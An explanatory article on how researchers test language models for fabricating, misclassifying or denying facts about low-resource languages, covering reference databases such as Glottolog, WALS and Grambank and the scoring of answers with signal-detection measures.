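# Measuring whether language models deny, misclassify, or fabricate facts about low-resource languages

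## What is being measured, and why small languages are hard for models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text, and most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have little text to learn from. People still ask models about these languages, so researchers have begun to measure whether a model identifies a language as real, puts it in the right family, gets its words and grammar right, and describes its speakers with basic respect. Most tests compare the model's answers with a database in which linguists have recorded facts about many languages.

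One example of the answers at issue comes from a June 2026 workshop on AI and the revival of Indigenous languages at Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles. Participants tested a public chatbot that offers to translate English into Ojibwe, an Indigenous language of Canada and the northern United States. They asked it for "I know him", and it gave "Niminwendaan" with a pronunciation guide. When they said this was wrong, it apologised and gave "Nindinaan" or "Nindinawem" just as confidently. According to *Ojibwe Chat*, the workshop's account of the test, the second answer was wrong too. The chatbot's site does not identify its maker. When participants asked who made it, the chatbot named OpenAI, which suggests a general-purpose model under an Ojibwe label, though a model's statement about its own origin is weak evidence.

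### Four ways to get a language wrong

Both Ojibwe answers are fabrications. Fabrication means stating as fact a word, rule, example or source that nothing supports, and in both answers the model gave an Ojibwe form a meaning it does not have. Fabricated words can still follow a language's rules. *Synthetic Fluency* (2025), a study of machine translation into Irish, counted 21 invented words from GPT-4 and 52 from a smaller model. GPT-4's inventions were harder to spot because 71% of them followed Irish rules of word formation, compared with 40% of the smaller model's.

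Misclassification means giving a language the wrong family, branch or status, or mistaking its text for another language. Google Translate identified a sample of Louisiana Creole, which a few thousand people speak, as the West African language Bambara and translated it as "I'm sure I did example to show coffee li marsh pa". *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) traces such errors to the starting assumptions of language-identification software, which give rare languages such low probabilities that they are never considered. Chatbots make similar mistakes. When a reporter for The Irish Times (2025) asked ChatGPT to speak Irish, it mistook this for a request for Scots Gaelic and replied in that language.

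Denial is saying or implying that a real language, or a real word in it, does not exist or is not real. *Do All Minority Languages Look the Same to GPT-3?* (Nguyen and Anderson, 2023) tested a predecessor of ChatGPT on the words for eye, fire, sun, moon and water in 1,419 language varieties. In 40 cases, the model claimed that the word it was given did not exist.

The fourth failure is dismissive framing, in which an answer's wording demeans a language or its speakers, whether or not its facts are right. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* that every model they tested linked dialect speakers with negative adjectives, and did so more strongly when the prompt named the dialect than when it included text in the dialect. Even a single label can be enough to demean a language. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024)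 point out in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* that "vernacular" and "dialect" often serve to rank Indigenous languages below colonial ones.

A single answer can contain several of these failures. When Nguyen and Anderson asked GPT-3 which language a word came from, its answers included Pig Latin, Sindarin (J. R. R. Tolkien's invented Elvish language) and "Gibberish". The last answer names the wrong language, implies that the right one is not a language, and is insulting. A scorer who checks only the language name will record one error and miss the others.

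In their Hawaiian example, GPT-3 correctly translated *mahina* as "moon", but when asked for the Hawaiian word for moon, it gave *lua*, the Portuguese word. It then translated *lua* from Hawaiian as "two", and when asked what language *lua* belongs to, it answered "Lua", a programming language. Whether the model got the Hawaiian word for moon right depended on the direction of translation, so a test with one question per fact would have recorded a pass or a failure and missed the inconsistency.

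### Hallucination and abstention

Hallucination is the general term for a fluent but false or unsupported answer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) distinguishes output that is wrong about the world from output that is unfaithful to a text the model was supposed to follow. Fabrication, misclassification and flat denial are all hallucinations in the first sense. Dismissive framing needs its own tests because a contemptuous sentence may contain no factual error.

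A model that lacks the answer can also abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. In one experiment, researchers gave ChatGPT 52 English words that had dropped out of use, such as "upknocking", the job of waking people before alarm clocks existed. According to the University of Kansas' *Researcher talks nonsense to ChatGPT to understand how it processes language*, it defined 36 correctly and did not recognise 11. It based three more definitions on words in foreign languages and made up meanings for the last two. Counting the 11 unrecognised words as errors would make the model look worse than it is, and leaving them out of the total would make it look better.

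Abstention and denial are hard to tell apart when a model is asked about a small language. "I have no information about it" is abstention and "there is no such language" is denial, but many replies fall somewhere between the two. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about terms that do not exist, sorts replies by how far the model treats the term as real. The replies range from doubting that the term exists, or assuming a typing error and offering a similar word, to inventing details. Doubt is the right response to a made-up term, but if someone asks about a real language with an unfamiliar name, the same reply directs them to a different language.

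### Knowing about a language and being able to use it

Being able to state facts about a language, such as which family it belongs to or where its verbs go, is different from being able to use it to hold a conversation, translate a letter or write a sentence that a speaker would accept. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) tests knowledge of such facts with multiple-choice questions like "How large is the consonant inventory in the English language?"

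A model can translate a language well without being able to describe it, just as a person can speak fluently without being able to explain the grammar. *Do Large Language Models Grasp the Grammar?* (2026), a study of Luxembourgish, found only a weak positive correlation between how well models translated and how well they understood the grammar. A good translation score is therefore poor evidence that a model can describe the language. Single words are a borderline case because translating one also involves stating a fact about the language. A model that gives the Ojibwe for "I know him" is also stating that this form has this meaning, which can be checked with a dictionary or a speaker.

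Most studies of "multilingual hallucination" measure factual errors that a model makes while answering in a language, rather than errors about the language itself. Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma (2026), in *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?*, asked models 99 questions in Burmese about the disease mpox. A wrong answer is an error about mpox and doesn't show whether the model knows how Burmese works. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) offers data for 215 languages and reports results for English, Danish, German and Icelandic, also using questions about the world.

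Results from such studies do not carry over to knowledge about languages. Working with 30 languages and six families of models, ul Islam and colleagues found that the hallucination rate, corrected for answer length, seemed unrelated to how much digital text a language has. Arčon and colleagues found that models' accuracy on questions about a language rises with its digital resources. These findings can both be true, because a model may have learned about mpox from English pages and be able to express it in Burmese, but most small languages have far fewer English pages about their consonants.

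The Burmese study does hold a warning for every test in this field. Its authors had a second program label each answer as agreeing with the reference answer (entailment), contradicting it, or neither (neutral), and defined the hallucination rate as

H = N_c / (N_e + N_n + N_c)

where N_c, N_e and N_n are the numbers of contradictions, entailments and neutral answers. A vague answer counts as neutral. It enlarges the denominator and leaves the numerator alone, so the rate falls. SeaLLM, a small regional model, scored about 5% without any worked examples in the prompt, among the lowest rates in the study, while 40 to 50% of its answers were generic. A model can reach a low error rate by saying very little, and only a separate count of right, wrong and empty answers will show it.

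### Low-resource and under-documented languages

A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data for a model to learn from. Labelled data are examples that people have marked with the right answer, such as sentences paired with translations. An under-documented language has been little described by linguists. Writers often treat the two terms as the same. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 papers that use the term "low-resource" and found no agreed definition. Some authors meant a shortage of data, others a shortage of speakers, experts or software, and some a lack of linguistic description.

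Japhug, a language of Sichuan in China, is low-resource but well described. The benchmark *LingGym* (2025), which draws its questions from full reference grammars, includes it. Moklen, an endangered language of the Thai coast, comes much closer to being under-documented. Spencer and Kongborrirak (2024) chose it for *Can LLMs Help Create Grammar?* because there was so little data to work from. A tester can use the grammar to show that a model is wrong about Japhug, but may have no reference for checking its answers about a language like Moklen.

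The most common scale of language resources comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). The paper compared languages by the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, a stand-in for unlabelled text, and found six clusters.

| Class | Name | Data available | Examples | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
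| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Virtually none | Warlpiri, Dahalo, Bora | 2,191 |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Navajo, Fijian | 222 |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Irish, Lao | 19 |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Much text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew, Afrikaans | 28 |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Very much text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Korean, Hungarian | 18 |
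| 5 | The Winners | Abundant data of both kinds | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 |

Class 0 contains 88% of the languages and has about a billion speakers in total, so a low-resource language does not necessarily have few speakers. Arčon and colleagues repeat these counts when they sort the languages of WALS, the World Atlas of Language Structures, by class. The counts add up to 2,485, but WALS covers 2,660 languages, so they are evidently the sizes of the original classes rather than counts of the languages in WALS.

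The classes are also coarse, so a test that reports one average for class 0 hides large differences between languages. Nigatu and colleagues compare two languages from that class, Warlpiri in Australia and Dahalo (Numma-guhooni to its speakers) in Kenya. Warlpiri has four times as many speakers, a stable community and software for browsing its dictionary, while Dahalo is endangered and shows no sign of digital support.

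### How a model comes by its facts

A model learns about languages mainly in pretraining. Developers have it predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection from the web and adjust its internal numbers after each error. The model learns facts about Ojibwe, for example, only to the extent that they help it predict sentences that mention Ojibwe, and most of those sentences are in English. Smart and colleagues note that English made up 93% of GPT-3's training data.

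Text about a language therefore matters here at least as much as text in it, but the six classes do not count the former. *LingBench++* (2025) infers from the classes that models are trained on only a small proportion of the world's languages, which is fair for text in those languages. A model trained on no pages in Warlpiri may still have been trained on many English pages about it, since linguists have studied Warlpiri for decades.

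Even when a language has text online, a model may not learn it. The word lists that Nguyen and Anderson used were on the web while OpenAI was gathering GPT-3's training data, 176 of them on Wikipedia, but in 1,272 of the 1,419 varieties GPT-3 could not produce any of the five words. OpenAI has not published that data, so outsiders cannot check how many of the lists it included. A likely explanation is that a fact which occurs only once or twice in billions of sentences has little effect on the model, and the patterns of bigger languages outweigh it. The errors fit this explanation, since GPT-3's mistranslations into Austronesian languages most often came out as Indonesian, and those into Niger-Congo languages as Swahili. *Structural Silence* (2026) describes a cycle that tends to widen the gap, in which languages with more text get better models, which attract more users and investment to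 those same languages.

Post-training follows pretraining and turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers and on ratings of its own replies, given by people or other programs. This stage shapes the assistant's manner more than its knowledge, including how sure it sounds and whether it will answer "I don't know". A rater who does not know Ojibwe has to judge replies about the language mostly by their manner.

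### Who relies on the answers

Learners are badly placed to catch a model's errors, because someone who needs to ask for the Ojibwe for "I know him" can't judge the answer. Teachers are often in the same position. In *What teachers need to know before using AI for Indigenous education*, Alterator, Maddox and colleagues (2025) asked Microsoft Copilot for a Welcome to Country, a ceremony in which Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander elders receive visitors on their land. Copilot instead wrote an Acknowledgement of Country and, unprompted, added phrases it attributed to an Indigenous language in which they do not exist. When the researchers objected, it removed the phrases without comment.

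Speakers encounter models' errors second-hand, in published books. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (First Peoples' Cultural Council, Endangered Languages Project and Pine, 2026) reports that sellers on Amazon and similar sites have offered AI-generated vocabulary books full of false information, under the names of authors who do not exist. It predicts that the harm will be greatest where few fluent speakers remain. This is plausible because fewer people can object, and one bad book makes up a larger share of everything in print in the language. *Synthetic Fluency* expresses less alarm about Irish, whose speakers have long reshaped English words to fit their own language, and leaves open whether a model's coinages erode Irish or add to it. That view depends on the community being large enough to decide which words to keep.

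Linguists use models to speed up transcription, glossing (the word-by-word labelling of a sentence's grammar) and the drafting of descriptions. Spencer and Kongborrirak gave a model Moklen data in its prompt, had it write up the grammar, and judged the approach promising. This use is open-book because the linguist supplies the evidence, whereas the Ojibwe learner got a closed-book answer from the model's memory. The model may still state a tidy rule that the data do not support, and there may be no second grammar to check it against.

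## The databases used as answer keys, and their limits

Checking a model's claims about two thousand languages against their grammars would take years, so most tests take their correct answers from databases whose compilers have already read the grammars. The compilers built these databases to compare languages and trace their history, not to test language models, and a gap or mistake in the data can cause a test to reject a correct answer or accept a false one.

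### What each database records and who decides

| Database | What it records | Who decides | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glottolog 5.3 | Languages, dialects, family trees and the works that describe them | Its editors, from published research | 7,674 spoken first languages, 246 families, 183 isolates (languages with no known relatives) |
| ISO 639-3 | A three-letter code for each language | The ISO 639 Maintenance Agency, after public comment | As complete as possible |
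| Ethnologue | How secure each language is and how much software supports it | SIL International, its publisher | Four levels of vitality, five of digital support |
| WALS | Sounds, grammar and vocabulary | Specialists, from published descriptions | 192 features, 2,660 languages |
| Grambank 1.0 | Grammar only | Linguists who follow written coding rules | 195 features, 2,467 languages |

The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig publishes Glottolog. *Glottolog 5.3* (Hammarström, Forkel and colleagues, 2026) gives every language, dialect and family a permanent identifier and lists 460,382 grammars, dictionaries, word lists and similar works. A tester can use that bibliography to check whether a low-resource language is also under-documented.

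Glottolog's *About Languoids* (2026) lists the questions its editors ask about each candidate language. They first want convincing evidence that speakers of every other known language would not understand it. The language of the Flecheiros, an uncontacted group in western Brazil, meets this condition because a neighbour from the people most likely to be related to them met them and could not understand them. The editors then ask whether anyone has recorded words with their meanings, whether the records survive, and whether a society used the language as its main means of communication. They need roughly 50 items of basic vocabulary to place a language in a family. Only 19 words survive of Gamela, an extinct language of Brazil. Glottolog lists 128 languages as unclassifiable, and a model that confidently names a family for one of them has gone beyond the evidence.

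ISO 639-3 covers a wider range of languages. ISO's *Codes for the representation of names of languages* includes living, extinct, ancient and constructed languages. According to HL7, a health data standards body, most of the living languages on the first list came from the 15th edition of Ethnologue, and SIL became the authority that handled requests for codes. Anyone can now comment on proposed changes before the agency decides. The ISO 639 Maintenance Agency's *ISO 639/MA Quarterly Newsletter* for the second quarter of 2024 listed proposals for comment, including removing Dek as a duplicate of Suma, treating Nathembo as a dialect of Koti, and adding a language called Yamben. The same issue announced a new code for Interslavic, a constructed language, so having an ISO code does not show that any community grew up speaking the language.

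WALS and Grambank are large tables with a row for each language and a column for each feature. Of Grambank's 195 features, 189 are yes-or-no questions and the other six concern word order.

The five sources are not fully independent. Martin Haspelmath is an editor of both WALS and Glottolog. Grambank identifies its languages through Glottolog, and Glottolog derives its endangerment ratings partly from Ethnologue. When two of the sources agree, one may be the source of the other's information.

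### From a field grammar to a database cell

Grambank's feature GB020 records whether a language has definite or specific articles, such as English "the". *LLM Agents as Computational Typologists* (Yang, Hammerly and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the feature's coding rules with an example from Aiton, a language of Assam in India. A sentence in linguist Stephen Morey's 2004 description of Assam's Tai languages, which include Aiton, means "Then the minister said". The labels under its words are "time", "that", "minister", "DEF" and "say". The word labelled DEF, for "definite", is *nɛ*.

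Coders enter 1 if a language has a form that can mark something as definite or specific without also indicating where it is. *Nɛ* meets this condition. The word labelled "that" probably would not have, because words like "that" usually indicate location. Aiton's cell therefore contains a 1, with Morey as the source, and a test built on Grambank will count "Aiton has no article" as a wrong answer.

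Coders can enter a 0 without an explicit statement that the language has no articles, as long as an otherwise comprehensive grammar mentions none and none appears in its examples or texts. This inference is usually safe, since a linguist who spends years describing a language is unlikely to overlook a word as common as "the". It would be less safe for a marker that speakers use only in, say, ritual speech.

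The third code, "?", means the grammar contains too little analysis to settle the question. Whether a cell gets 0 or "?" depends on how comprehensive the coder thinks the grammar is, so two careful coders could disagree. An empty cell means the database has no coding for that feature in that language. Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages*, treat both "?" and empty cells as missing data, which suits their purpose of measuring how similar languages are. A test of models that does the same discards the only cells where the right answer is that nobody can tell from the sources.

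Yang and colleagues had models code languages from their grammars and kept "?" as a possible answer. In their error analysis of one model, Qwen3.6-27B, 67.2% of the wrong answers where the key had "?" were 0 and 30.8% were 1. They describe these as uncertain cases forced into definite categories. But any wrong answer in those cases has to be something other than "?", so these percentages don't measure how often the model failed to answer "?" when it should have. The lean towards 0 does suggest that the model often treated a thin description as evidence that a feature was absent. The model did sometimes answer "?", which made up 44% of its errors on cells coded 0.

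### Gaps, errors and forced choices

WALS has 192 features and 2,660 languages, and linguists have filled 76,475 of the 510,720 possible cells, or about 15%. The best-covered feature has values for 1,518 languages and the worst-covered has values for five. Many languages have only a handful of values, and if a language has five, one lucky guess raises a model's accuracy on that language by 20 percentage points.

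Arčon and colleagues therefore repeated part of their analysis on a sample of 100 languages chosen by the WALS editors, each with 95 to 159 features. The correlation between a language's digital resources and GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.23 across all of WALS and 0.73 in the sample. Sparse coverage probably explains part of the difference. Another part may arise because the full set has so many class 0 languages that digital resources vary little across it.

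Testers cannot safely fill the gaps with data from related languages. Ploeger and colleagues looked up the most similar language for each language in Grambank, and in 32% of cases it belonged to a different family.

Some entries in these databases are wrong. Yang and colleagues, citing Haspelmath, report that a small percentage of the coded features in some languages are inaccurate. Glottolog's editors say they took most of their dialect information from an earlier project, and that it contains many known errors they have not had the resources to correct. A test of whether models recognise dialects would inherit those errors if it used this information as its answer key.

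Other cells depend on one linguist's choice of terms. In Papuan Malay, the words *suda*, *masi* and *blum* express whether something has already happened, is still happening or has not happened yet. A model that Yang and colleagues tested classified them as auxiliaries, like English "have" in "have eaten". The linguist who wrote the reference grammar calls them adverbs, so the answer was marked wrong. That model had misread the source it was given. But a model that answered from memory, and had learned a different linguist's analysis, would lose the same mark over a difference of opinion.

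Even a correct value can be too simple. WALS gives each language one value per feature, and it lists English as "adjective-noun", although English speakers also put the adjective last in phrases like "something strange" and "the best seats available". Arčon and colleagues acknowledge that fixed categories do not always match the graded, context-dependent patterns that researchers find in real texts. Grambank partly addresses this problem by allowing "both" as an answer to its word-order questions, so a model's answer of "both" might be right according to Grambank and wrong according to WALS.

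WALS also sorts some numbers into bands, such as "small" to "large" for the number of consonants. The question that Arčon and colleagues print gives these labels without the boundaries, so a model that can correctly state how many consonants a language has could still choose the wrong band.

### Disputed families and dialects

Glottolog's editors call their classification their "best guess". They put languages in one family when common ancestry best explains their similarities, and that judgement can change. Many linguists long believed that Puinave and the Nadahup and Kakua-Nukak languages of north-western Amazonia were related. As scholars learned more about these languages, they came to favour borrowing, chance and errors in the data as the explanation for the similarities. A model trained on older books could repeat the once accepted classification.

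Some disputes are about very large groups. Ploeger and colleagues quote the linguist R. M. W. Dixon, who wrote that one searches "in vain" for proof of the Niger-Congo family. Other linguists assign more than 1,000 African languages to it. WALS treats Niger-Congo as a family, so a test built on WALS would mark answers that follow Dixon's view as wrong for every one of those languages.

Isolates can be just as contentious. *From Isolates to Families* (Blum, Herbold and List, 2025) discusses Bangime, a language of Mali that linguists consider an isolate. Its speakers consider it related to the neighbouring Dogon languages, with which it has long been in contact. A model that calls Bangime a Dogon language would therefore be wrong by the linguists' standard, even though the speakers would agree with it. Recent work has proposed that even Basque, the textbook isolate, shares an ancestor with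 the Indo-European languages.

ISO also changes which varieties it counts as separate languages. In January 2009 it merged Northern Kaqchikel into Kaqchikel, a Mayan language of Guatemala. According to the request for the change, preserved on Glottolog's *Bookkeeping* page for Northern Kaqchikel, specialists recognised far fewer Mayan languages than the standard listed. Many people class Shaetlan, the speech of Shetland, as a dialect of Scots, but Ewell's *Registration form for 'scz'* records that it received its own ISO code on 15 October 2025.

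Glottolog and ISO both aim to separate languages whose speakers cannot understand each other, but their classifications can still differ. *ISO 639 Deprecation Requests*, a draft from Unicode CLDR, the group that supplies language data to most of the world's software, criticizes ISO for sometimes giving the same language several codes.

### Languages that never existed

Until February 2014 the ISO list included Emok, supposedly an extinct language of Paraguay. Glottolog's *Bookkeeping* page for Emok quotes the request that led ISO to withdraw it. The anthropologist Branislava Susnik had proposed that Toba groups around the tannin factories of Puerto Casado blended with the Maskoy to form a new people, the Emok-Toba. The researchers who requested the withdrawal found that the indigenous people of the tannin ports descended entirely from peoples who speak Enlhet-Enenlhet languages. In those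 languages *emmo'ok* just means "our neighbour". The researchers found no examples of Emok, either in use or in Susnik's work.

Glottolog never deletes an identifier, so Emok, a language that never existed, still has a page that lists its endangerment status as "extinct". A script that collected every entry with a status would turn Emok into a test question, and the scorer would mark a model wrong for correctly denying that the language existed.

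Emok is one of several such cases. Doug Ewell files the forms that update the internet's registry of language tags to match ISO's changes, and some of them record languages that ISO retired as non-existent: Imeraguen in *639-3 changes, part 1* (2015), Savara in *ISO 639-3 change requests* (2016), Mina of India in *ISO 639-3 changes* (2019) and Arma in *Forms for ISO 639-3 changes* (2020). All four had been in the registry since July 2009. Arma stayed for more than ten years, long enough for websites and datasets to copy it, so a model that describes Arma as a real language may have learned about it from what was then a standard reference.

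A language may be withdrawn from one database but remain in another. Ethnologue once listed Yarsun as an Austronesian language of northern New Guinea. Glottolog's editors now put it among languages based on a misunderstanding, because later research found too little evidence that it was ever a distinct language. They note that it still has an ISO code. If a model denies that Yarsun exists, a tester will count the answer as right using Glottolog but wrong using ISO.

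A withdrawn code does not always mean that the language never existed, though. People still speak Northern Kaqchikel, for example, even though its code was withdrawn. ISO's records give a reason for each withdrawal, such as "merge" or "non-existent", and of these two only "non-existent" supports the claim that nobody ever spoke the language.

### Whether the model has already read the key

All of these databases have public websites, so the answers may be in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. A model that has memorised WALS could score well on a test built from it and still be unable to answer questions about the languages and features WALS leaves out. It would also have learned the mistakes in WALS, which the test would mark as correct.

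Arčon and colleagues consider this possibility but argue that direct recall was probably not an important factor, because accuracy was low overall and varied systematically between languages and areas of grammar. Low scores are evidence against the models having memorized every cell, but weaker evidence against partial recall. A model would most easily remember the cells for languages that the web discusses often, and the models did best on those languages, so the variation fits recall as well as it fits real knowledge.

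Rephrasing the questions can help check whether a model is relying on memorised text. For example, the WALS feature "The Position of Negative Morphemes in SOV Languages" has a value labelled "NegSOV". Arčon and colleagues reworded this value as "Negative word before the subject, object, and verb", which a model cannot match to the original label by wording alone. They rewrote the complex features in this way and suggest extending the method to all 192 features. It would be most useful to ask each question in both wordings, because a much lower score on the new wording would suggest memorisation.

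Yang and colleagues also ran a separate experiment on general rules about languages, such as the rule that subjects almost always come before objects. They reversed or scrambled ten well-known rules to produce false ones that were unlikely to appear word for word in any training data. A model that only recognised familiar phrases would tend to accept the false versions too.

Newly added entries offer a stricter check, because a model cannot have read an entry that did not exist when its training data ended. Ewell (2026), in *Records and registration forms for April 2026 ISO 639 changes*, lists new codes for Kurdish Sign Language and Tugunese, both effective from 15 April 2026. A model may already have read about Tugunese under its other names, Batavian Portuguese Creole and Mardijker Creole, but a right answer would then reflect knowledge of the language, which is what the tester wants to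 measure. Such entries are scarce, though. Ewell's list has 16 new or changed entries, and at least half only change names. Arčon and colleagues suggest new features instead, which would produce a question for every language that someone codes, but linguists would have to go back to the grammars to work out the answers.

### Using the keys with care

A tester should use a single version of each database and report the version number with the results. Hammarström and colleagues released *Glottolog database 5.2* (2025) on 27 May 2025, *Glottolog database 5.2.1* (2025) fifteen days later and *Glottolog database 5.3* (2026) on 2 March 2026. A link to the Glottolog website doesn't identify the version used, because the site always shows the latest release, but each release has a permanent archived copy.

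Language names can also change. The April 2026 changes made Ktunaxa the main ISO name for the language that Arčon and colleagues tested as Kutenai. They also renamed "Male (Papua New Guinea)" to Soq and gave the plain name "Male" to a language of Ethiopia. The tester should store the ISO code with each question and accept older names in the answers. If a name is ambiguous, the question should also include where the language is spoken.

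Disputed items should be removed from the test or marked so that the tester can report results with and without them. The tester can find many of them with little effort by comparing Glottolog with ISO, and more by checking ISO's change requests. For items about language families, marking is usually better than removal, because a test without the contested African and Amazonian languages would leave out many of the languages it was meant to cover.

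"Unknown" should remain a valid answer. In the prompt printed by Arčon and colleagues, the model must "answer with one of the options only", and "unknown" is not an option, so a model that follows the instructions has to guess when it does not know. A test based on Grambank can offer "unknown" and count it as correct wherever the cell contains "?". Empty cells should not be scored because they contain no answer to check against. For a cell coded 0, a reply such as "grammars of this language describe no article" is as accurate as the cell itself, and a scorer who accepts only a flat "no" requires more certainty than the linguists had.

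## Testing whether a model accepts that a language exists

The most basic fact in any of these databases is that a language exists. The first broad evidence that models get this wrong came when Nguyen and Anderson tested GPT-3 on five basic words in 1,419 language varieties. They gave the model the meaning and asked for the word, then did the reverse. They also had it translate its own answers back into English and name the language each word came from.

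| Task | Varieties with none of the five right | Varieties with all five right |
|---|---|---|
| Give the word for a meaning | 1,272 | 29 |
| Give the meaning of a word | 1,209 | 20 |
| Translate its own word back to the same meaning | 811 | 69 |
| Name the language of a word | 1,350 | 9 |

GPT-3 translated at least one of its own words back to the original meaning in 608 varieties, but it had produced a correct word in only 147. A tester therefore can't treat a model's consistency with itself as a sign that it knows the language. The test in the last row of the table is a little too strict, because one word can belong to several languages. *Mata* means "eye" in Malay, Tagalog and many related languages, so a model that sees only the word can't tell which language the tester has in mind.

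If every variety supplied all five words, GPT-3 was given 7,095 words, and it claimed in only 40 cases that a word did not exist. Some of those denials may have been correct, because Nguyen and Anderson also asked GPT-3 to identify words it had produced itself, and it may have denied words it had made up. Most of the words it produced were wrong, and Nguyen and Anderson do not say how many of the 40 denials concerned them.

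Much more often, GPT-3 assigned a real word to the wrong language. It identified most words from Pama-Nyungan, the largest family of Australian languages, as Dinka, a language of South Sudan. In 30 cases it answered "Aboriginal" or "Aboriginal Australian", neither of which is a language. Besides Sindarin and Pig Latin, it named Wakanda, a fictional African country in Marvel comics. Nguyen and Anderson group these answers with the 40 denials, since telling speakers that their word for "fire" comes from a fantasy novel also denies that their language is real.

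### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this test on a model from 2025 or 2026, though newer studies cover parts of it. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (Zhang, Aycock and Miyao, 2026) gave three recent models 16 sentences in each of 195 languages, with English translations. The models correctly named between 59% and 80% of the languages, counting any recognised variant of a name. This is far better than GPT-3 did, but the task is easier, because 16 sentences contain many more clues than one word and all 195 languages have enough resources that someone has translated a test corpus into them. Results are worse for some languages outside that group. In *Advancing Uto-Aztecan Language Technologies* (2025), GPT-4o recognised only 56 of 412 entries in Comanche, an endangered language of the United States.

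Ramji and Ramji found something closer to denial in *Inductive Linguistic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024). They gave models a few translated sentences in a very low-resource language and asked them to translate one more. When the language was an isolate, the models often took it to be imaginary, but when the prompt first asked about its family, they described it as an isolate. For Bangime, an isolate spoken in Mali, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 either borrowed from neighbouring languages such as Dogon or made up a language called "Xangime" and wrote example sentences in it. Oddly, this raised GPT-4o's score on the Bangime puzzles from 27.8% to 50%.

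Ramji and Ramji do not count how often the models called a language imaginary. A few sentences with no context may also look like an exercise in an invented language, so the result doesn't show what the models would have said if asked whether Bangime exists.

### Why the test needs invented names

Asking that question directly about only real languages would not be enough, because a model that answers yes to every name, including invented ones, would get a perfect score.

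Psychologists met the same problem in people who exaggerate what they know. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) asked people how familiar they were with 150 names and terms, a fifth of them invented. Claiming to know a real item is a hit, and claiming to know an invented one is a false alarm. Not recognising a real item is a miss, and not recognising an invented one is a correct rejection. Paulhus and colleagues scored knowledge separately from over-claiming, because a person who claims to know everything gets as many hits as an expert.

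*Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports that a GPT model got a perfect score on this questionnaire twice, and the researchers dropped the measure. The questionnaire had been in use for more than 20 years by then, so the model may have learned from its training data which items were fake. A test of languages needs made-up names that nobody has published as fakes.

Suppose a tester asks two models about 200 real languages and 200 invented ones. Model A accepts 190 of the real names and 120 of the invented ones. Model B is more cautious and accepts 110 real names and 10 invented ones.

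| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real names accepted | 190 of 200 | 110 of 200 |
| Invented names accepted | 120 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 75% |
| Hit rate (H) | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.39 | 1.77 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.95 | 0.76 |

Accuracy is the share of the 400 answers that are right. Model A accepts 190 real names and rejects 80 invented ones, so it gets 270 right, or 67.5%. Model B gets 300 right, or 75%.

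Sensitivity measures how well a model separates real names from invented ones, however willing it is to say yes. The calculation, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, assumes that every name produces some degree of familiarity, that real names produce more on average, and that the model says yes above some threshold. If familiarity follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of name, the distance between the two averages is

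d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For model A this is 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39, and for model B it is 0.13 − (−1.64) = 1.77. A model that guesses scores zero.

The criterion shows where the threshold lies:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A negative value means the model leans towards yes, and a positive value means it leans towards no. Model A leans towards yes and fabricates, answering yes for 120 languages for which there is no evidence, while Model B leans towards no and rejects 90 languages that people speak or once spoke.

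Model B scores higher on both accuracy and sensitivity, but this depends on half of the names being invented. When people ask a chatbot about a language, it is nearly always a real one. If 95% of their questions concerned real languages, model A would be right 92% of the time and model B 57%. Model B's lead in sensitivity is also uncertain. With 200 names of each kind, the difference of 0.38 has a standard error of about 0.25, so chance could easily have produced it, and the models may not differ at all in how well they distinguish real languages from invented ones. The difference of 1.7 in the criterion has a standard error of about 0.12, so the models clearly differ in how readily they answer yes.

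The calculation fails if a model accepts none of the invented names, because z(0) is infinite. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to the number of names accepted and 1 to the total, for both real and invented names. A model that accepts none of 200 invented names then has a false-alarm rate of 0.0025.

The example also treats every answer as yes or no. If 80 of model B's 90 rejections were "I don't know this language" and 10 were "there is no such language", model B would deny 5% of the real languages, the most that model A could have denied. A tester should therefore count acceptance, denial and abstention separately, and combine denials with abstentions only to calculate d′ and c.

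### PhantomBench and its invented concepts

The largest recent test of this kind is *PhantomBench*, which has 62,411 nonexistent concepts built from 17 sets of real ones. For technical terms, *PhantomBench* split words at the boundaries of common prefixes and suffixes, joined parts of two different words, and put the result into an existing term. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" gave "entermolecule", which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For events, creative works and places, it combined a common pattern with a rarer phrase. For example, "Methods in", which is common in conference names, became "Methods in Intelligent Human".

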